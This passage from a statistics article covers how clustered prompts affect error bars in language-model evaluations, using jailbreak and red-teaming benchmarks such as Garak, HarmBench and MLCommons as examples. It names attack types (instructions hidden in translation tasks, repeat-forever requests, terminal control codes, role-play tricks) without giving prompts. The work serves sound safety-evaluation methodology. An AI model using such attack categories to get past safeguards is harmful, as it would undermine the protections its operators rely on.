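It is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The team computed it for parts of Garak, a scanner that probes language models for security weaknesses, and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| Prompts | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|
| Garak, instructions hidden in a translation task | 0.880 |
| Garak, requests to repeat a word forever | 0.814 |
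| Garak, requests for terminal control codes | 0.756 |
| Garak, requests for JavaScript code | 0.726 |
| HarmBench, requests with context | 0.662 |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 0.632 |
| HarmBench, copyright | 0.609 |

All the values exceed 0.5, but text never fills an embedding space evenly, so almost any set of prompts would probably pass this test. The ranking is also doubtful, because HarmBench's copyright prompts have the lowest value even though Llewellyn and colleagues elsewhere describe them as falling into highly distinct groups.

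Their Bayesian model doesn't need cluster labels, unlike HiBayES. It works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters S from a prior.
2. Group the prompts into S clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Give each cluster one success rate for the attack, shared by all its prompts. Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the cluster's results update it.
4. Average the cluster rates, with equal weight for each cluster.
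5. Repeat 10,000 times, and give each repetition a weight according to how well its clusters explain the results.

The team ran four Garak attacks 25 times per prompt on two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. To measure prediction error, they held out a fifth of the prompts at a time. Their model's average error was 4% to 73% lower than that of models that ignore clusters. The reduction was largest for terminal control codes and smallest for hidden translation instructions.

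Llewellyn and colleagues also conclude that standard methods overestimate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This factor is the number of prompts divided by the inferred number of clusters, and it depends strongly on the prior. For 64 prompts, the prior puts about 95% of its probability between 22 and 44 clusters, which implies a factor between 1.5 and 2.9. The team reports that other diffuse priors gave similar results. Still, a factor near 2 is weak evidence of clustering, because the prior alone implies a factor of about that size. A factor of 5.6 must reflect a strong pattern in the results.

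A more serious problem is that the team's corrected intervals are all narrower than the naive ones, although correcting for dependence should normally widen an interval. There are 16 of them, one for each combination of four attacks, two models and two kinds of embedding. For the terminal control code attack on Mamba, the naive interval for the success rate is 0.22 to 0.40 and the corrected one is 0.24 to 0.28.

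The reason is a mismatch of targets, as in Pilditch's simulations. The model averages the rates of the clusters in the benchmark, which 25 runs per prompt measure precisely, and leaves out the variation between clusters. The naive interval implies that the success rates of the 58 prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the prompts amount to 30 independent clusters that vary as much, the standard error for new clusters is 0.35/√30, or about 0.064. The interval should then run from roughly 0.13 to 0.39, wider than the naive interval.

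The prediction test could not reveal this because Llewellyn and colleagues used human labels to spread each cluster over all five parts of the data. The model therefore predicted new prompts from clusters it had mostly seen before. Testing it on new clusters would require holding out whole clusters.

Weighting clusters equally also changes what the score measures. Attacks for terminal control codes succeed 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia when every prompt counts equally. The rates are 26% and 24% when every embedding cluster counts equally, and 20% and 23% when every hand-labelled cluster does, so Mamba looks safer only with the hand-labelled clusters. The team treats the prompt-weighted average as biased, but it is biased only as an estimate of the average over clusters. If an evaluator gives equal weight to clusters drawn by an algorithm, the algorithm's clustering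 also determines which average the score estimates.

### Does similar wording mean correlated failure?

Clustering by wording helps only if prompts with similar wording tend to fail together. The lower prediction errors suggest that they do for some Garak attacks. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pairs of prompts with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of success across models, using four benchmarks with 8 to 14 models each.

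One study found a significant link between the similarity of prompts and the similarity of a model's results only for a news summarization test. In ANLI, a test of logical inference, similar prompts did not predict similar results. But people had written down why a model got each ANLI question wrong, and the similarity of those explanations did predict similar results. A model can fail two questions on unrelated subjects because both require arithmetic. In a safety test, two requests on unrelated subjects may both succeed because they use the same role-play trick, but embeddings may group requests by subject rather than by trick.

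Nearly identical prompts can also fail separately. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how reliably models answer easy questions, using 136 families of four similar prompts. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one prompt that ever failed. The chance of getting a whole family right was 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than if prompts failed independently. For a model that handles 95% of prompts reliably, an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.15 would produce a gap of about 3 points. The small model in Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot had a ρ of 0.74. The difference may arise because a small model lacks the method for some types of problem, while the best models make isolated mistakes on easy ones.

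### Checking with residuals across many models

An evaluator can check more directly whether items are related by using results from many earlier AI systems. The evaluator fits a model that predicts each result from the system's overall ability and the item's difficulty, then subtracts the predictions from the actual results. If the remaining errors, or *residuals*, of two items rise and fall together across AI systems, the items share something beyond difficulty. Psychometricians call this correlation Yen's Q3. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related score test, which estimates whether the model would fit better if it allowed two items' errors to correlate.

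Residual correlations suit comparisons between models particularly well, because they leave out difficulty that all systems share and reflect the tendency of some systems to do unusually well or badly on a group of items. In one family of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. That prompt is simply hard, so its difficulty would mostly cancel out when models are compared.

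*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average Q3 values of 0.004 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.002 for the mathematics test GSM8K. About 1% of HellaSwag's item pairs had values above 0.20, probably because they shared templates or topics. The paper concludes that the items are close enough to independent for choosing questions adaptively.

Error bars may need to be much wider to account for clustering, even when the average correlation over all pairs of prompts is near zero. In the running example, only 3.8% of pairs share a template, so the average correlation is just 0.2 × 0.038 = 0.0076. But each prompt is paired with 499 others, so the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.0076, or about 4.8.

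A better check compares the average residual correlation between prompts in the same suspected block with the average between prompts in different blocks. If prompts from the same template average 0.15 and other pairs average zero, the prompts are clustered by template. If prompts by the same author but from different templates average 0.05 rather than zero, they are clustered by author too. Correlations between individual pairs of prompts are too noisy to define blocks. With 30 unrelated AI systems, chance alone gives these correlations a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the noise is greater if some systems share a developer, because they provide less independent information.

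### Items that belong to several clusters at once

Some clusters overlap instead of fitting inside one another. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, each prompt combines one of 264 harmful requests (seeds) with one of up to eleven attacks. Suppose that every seed goes through all eleven attacks, with correlations of 0.2 between prompts that share a seed and 0.02 between prompts that share an attack. The design effect is then

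1 + 10 × 0.2 + 263 × 0.02 ≈ 8.3

An evaluator who clusters only by seed would estimate about 3, and a nominal 5% test of a claim about new seeds and new attacks would give a false positive 24% of the time.

*Two-way clustering* counts both kinds of correlation. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, give the standard formula, which for this benchmark becomes

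V = V_seed + V_attack − V_prompt

V_seed is the variance estimate with seeds as clusters, V_attack is the estimate with attacks as clusters, and V_prompt is the ordinary estimate. The first two both include each prompt's own variance, so the formula subtracts it once. In the example, the design effects are about 3, 6 and 1, so the combined design effect is about 3 + 6 − 1 = 8.

The same method works for a benchmark whose items are grouped by template, source document and author. An evaluator adds the variance estimates for the three groupings, subtracts those for each pair of groupings combined, and adds back the one for all three combined. If each template comes from only one document, the template terms cancel, leaving the estimate for documents and authors. If each document also has only one author, the groupings are nested and only the author term remains. This agrees with the common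 advice to cluster at the coarsest level.

Two-way clustering also has a bootstrap version, the *pigeonhole bootstrap*. It draws seeds and attacks separately, each with replacement, and keeps the result for every combination. If it draws a seed twice and an attack three times, the prompt that combines them counts six times.

The evidence on small samples is mixed. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that this bootstrap is valid as the number of clusters grows, and reports coverage close to nominal in simulations with as few as five clusters in each dimension. This may be partly because the bootstrap counts variation specific to single prompts about three times, which widens the intervals when clusters matter little.

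Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026) are less optimistic in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*. They point out that the two-way variance formula can give a negative variance, and that tests based on standard errors or bootstraps can have badly wrong error rates when there are few effective clusters or the data contain extreme values. An evaluator with eleven attacks, some of which may succeed far more often than others, should expect such problems.

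Guo and colleagues offer a permutation test that is valid for any number of clusters. It arranges the results in a grid, with seeds as rows and attacks as columns, and shuffles whole rows and whole columns. The shuffling is valid if the errors are *doubly exchangeable*, meaning that neither shuffle changes their joint distribution. This holds, for example, when each error is the sum of a random seed effect, a random attack effect and independent noise. The test can be used in a regression with other variables, though it is then slightly conservative. If some combinations are missing, the test uses a part of the grid that is complete.

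This test could show, for example, whether longer jailbreak prompts succeed more often. It cannot show whether model A is safer than model B on average, because shuffling rows and columns leaves the overall difference unchanged. Sign-flipping is also a poor fit for the grid, because flipping signs separately for each seed ignores the correlation between prompts that share an attack, and flipping them separately for each attack ignores the correlation between prompts that share a seed.

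One solution is to treat the 264 seeds as fixed and limit the claim to new attacks on these particular requests. An evaluator can then add up the differences between the two models for each attack and flip the signs of the eleven totals, which gives 2,048 patterns. The test supports this narrower claim if the differences are roughly symmetric under the null hypothesis.

### Testing the level of clustering

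When clusters are nested, an evaluator can test whether the finer level is enough. In BBQ, for example, the question is whether templates on the same stereotype still give correlated results. MacKinnon and colleagues compare the variance estimates at the two levels. For a simple average, the difference between them depends on

θ̂ = Σ_g Σ_h Σ_{h′≠h} s_gh s_gh′

where s_gh is the surplus of biased answers on template h of stereotype g. Two templates with surpluses of 6 and 4 add 48, because the sum includes the pair in both orders, while surpluses of 6 and −2 subtract 24. If templates are independent, θ̂ should be close to zero. The test divides it by its standard error, the square root of

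2 Σ_g [(Σ_h s_gh²)² − Σ_h s_gh⁴]

and compares the result with a normal curve. When there are few coarse clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a wild cluster bootstrap instead, with templates as the clusters.

When there are several possible levels of clustering, one procedure starts by testing single items against the finest clusters, moves up one level after each rejection, and stops at the first test that doesn't reject. In large samples, it almost never chooses a level that is too fine.

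Benchmarks are often too small for that guarantee to help. Suppose 25 stereotypes have two templates each, and the two surpluses correlate at 0.3. A one-sided 5% test detects this correlation only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator would keep templates as the clusters, and later comparisons would have a false positive rate of about 9%. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak grounds for using the finer level.

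Another test, by Ibragimov and Müller, estimates the result separately in each coarse cluster and can reject too often when each coarse cluster contains few fine ones. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) proposes a test that works with a small, fixed number of coarse clusters but needs the fine clusters to be large, so it cannot test whether single items are independent. The paper presents the test as a robustness check and notes that different quantities may need different levels of clustering. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore test the differences between their scores, because a level that suits either model's score may be wrong for the difference.

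A test also cannot establish why a grouping matters, as MATH-500 showed, and the available labels may all be too fine, as in GSM-Symbolic.

### Reporting several levels without choosing a favourite

MacKinnon and colleagues suggest reporting confidence intervals for every level that seems plausible, and using the tests to rule out levels that the data clearly contradict. For a safety benchmark, this could mean reporting one interval with templates as blocks, one with source documents and one with authors. If all three exclude zero, the uncertainty about the blocks does not affect the conclusion. If only the template-level interval excludes zero, the finding depends on the assumption that templates from the same document are independent, and readers should be told this.

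Choosing the clustering level after seeing the results can inflate the false positive rate. An evaluator who tries several levels and reports whichever gives a significant difference has a false positive rate at least as high as that of the worst level tried. In the running example, trying both single prompts and templates gives a rate of at least 37%, even though the template-level test is sound. Cao and colleagues warn against choosing between their two preferred tests in this way, and advise researchers to settle on one or report both.

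The opposite rule is to claim a difference only when the resampling test detects one at every plausible level of clustering. The false positive rate then cannot exceed that of the most reliable level, so one valid level is enough to keep it at or below 5%. This rule reduces power, especially if the coarsest level has only six or seven blocks.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by fixing the main level before they run the models. They can base that choice on the prompt texts, the records of how the benchmark was made and the results of earlier models. They should not use the results of the models being compared, because blocks chosen to fit those results may make the difference between the models look more certain than it is.
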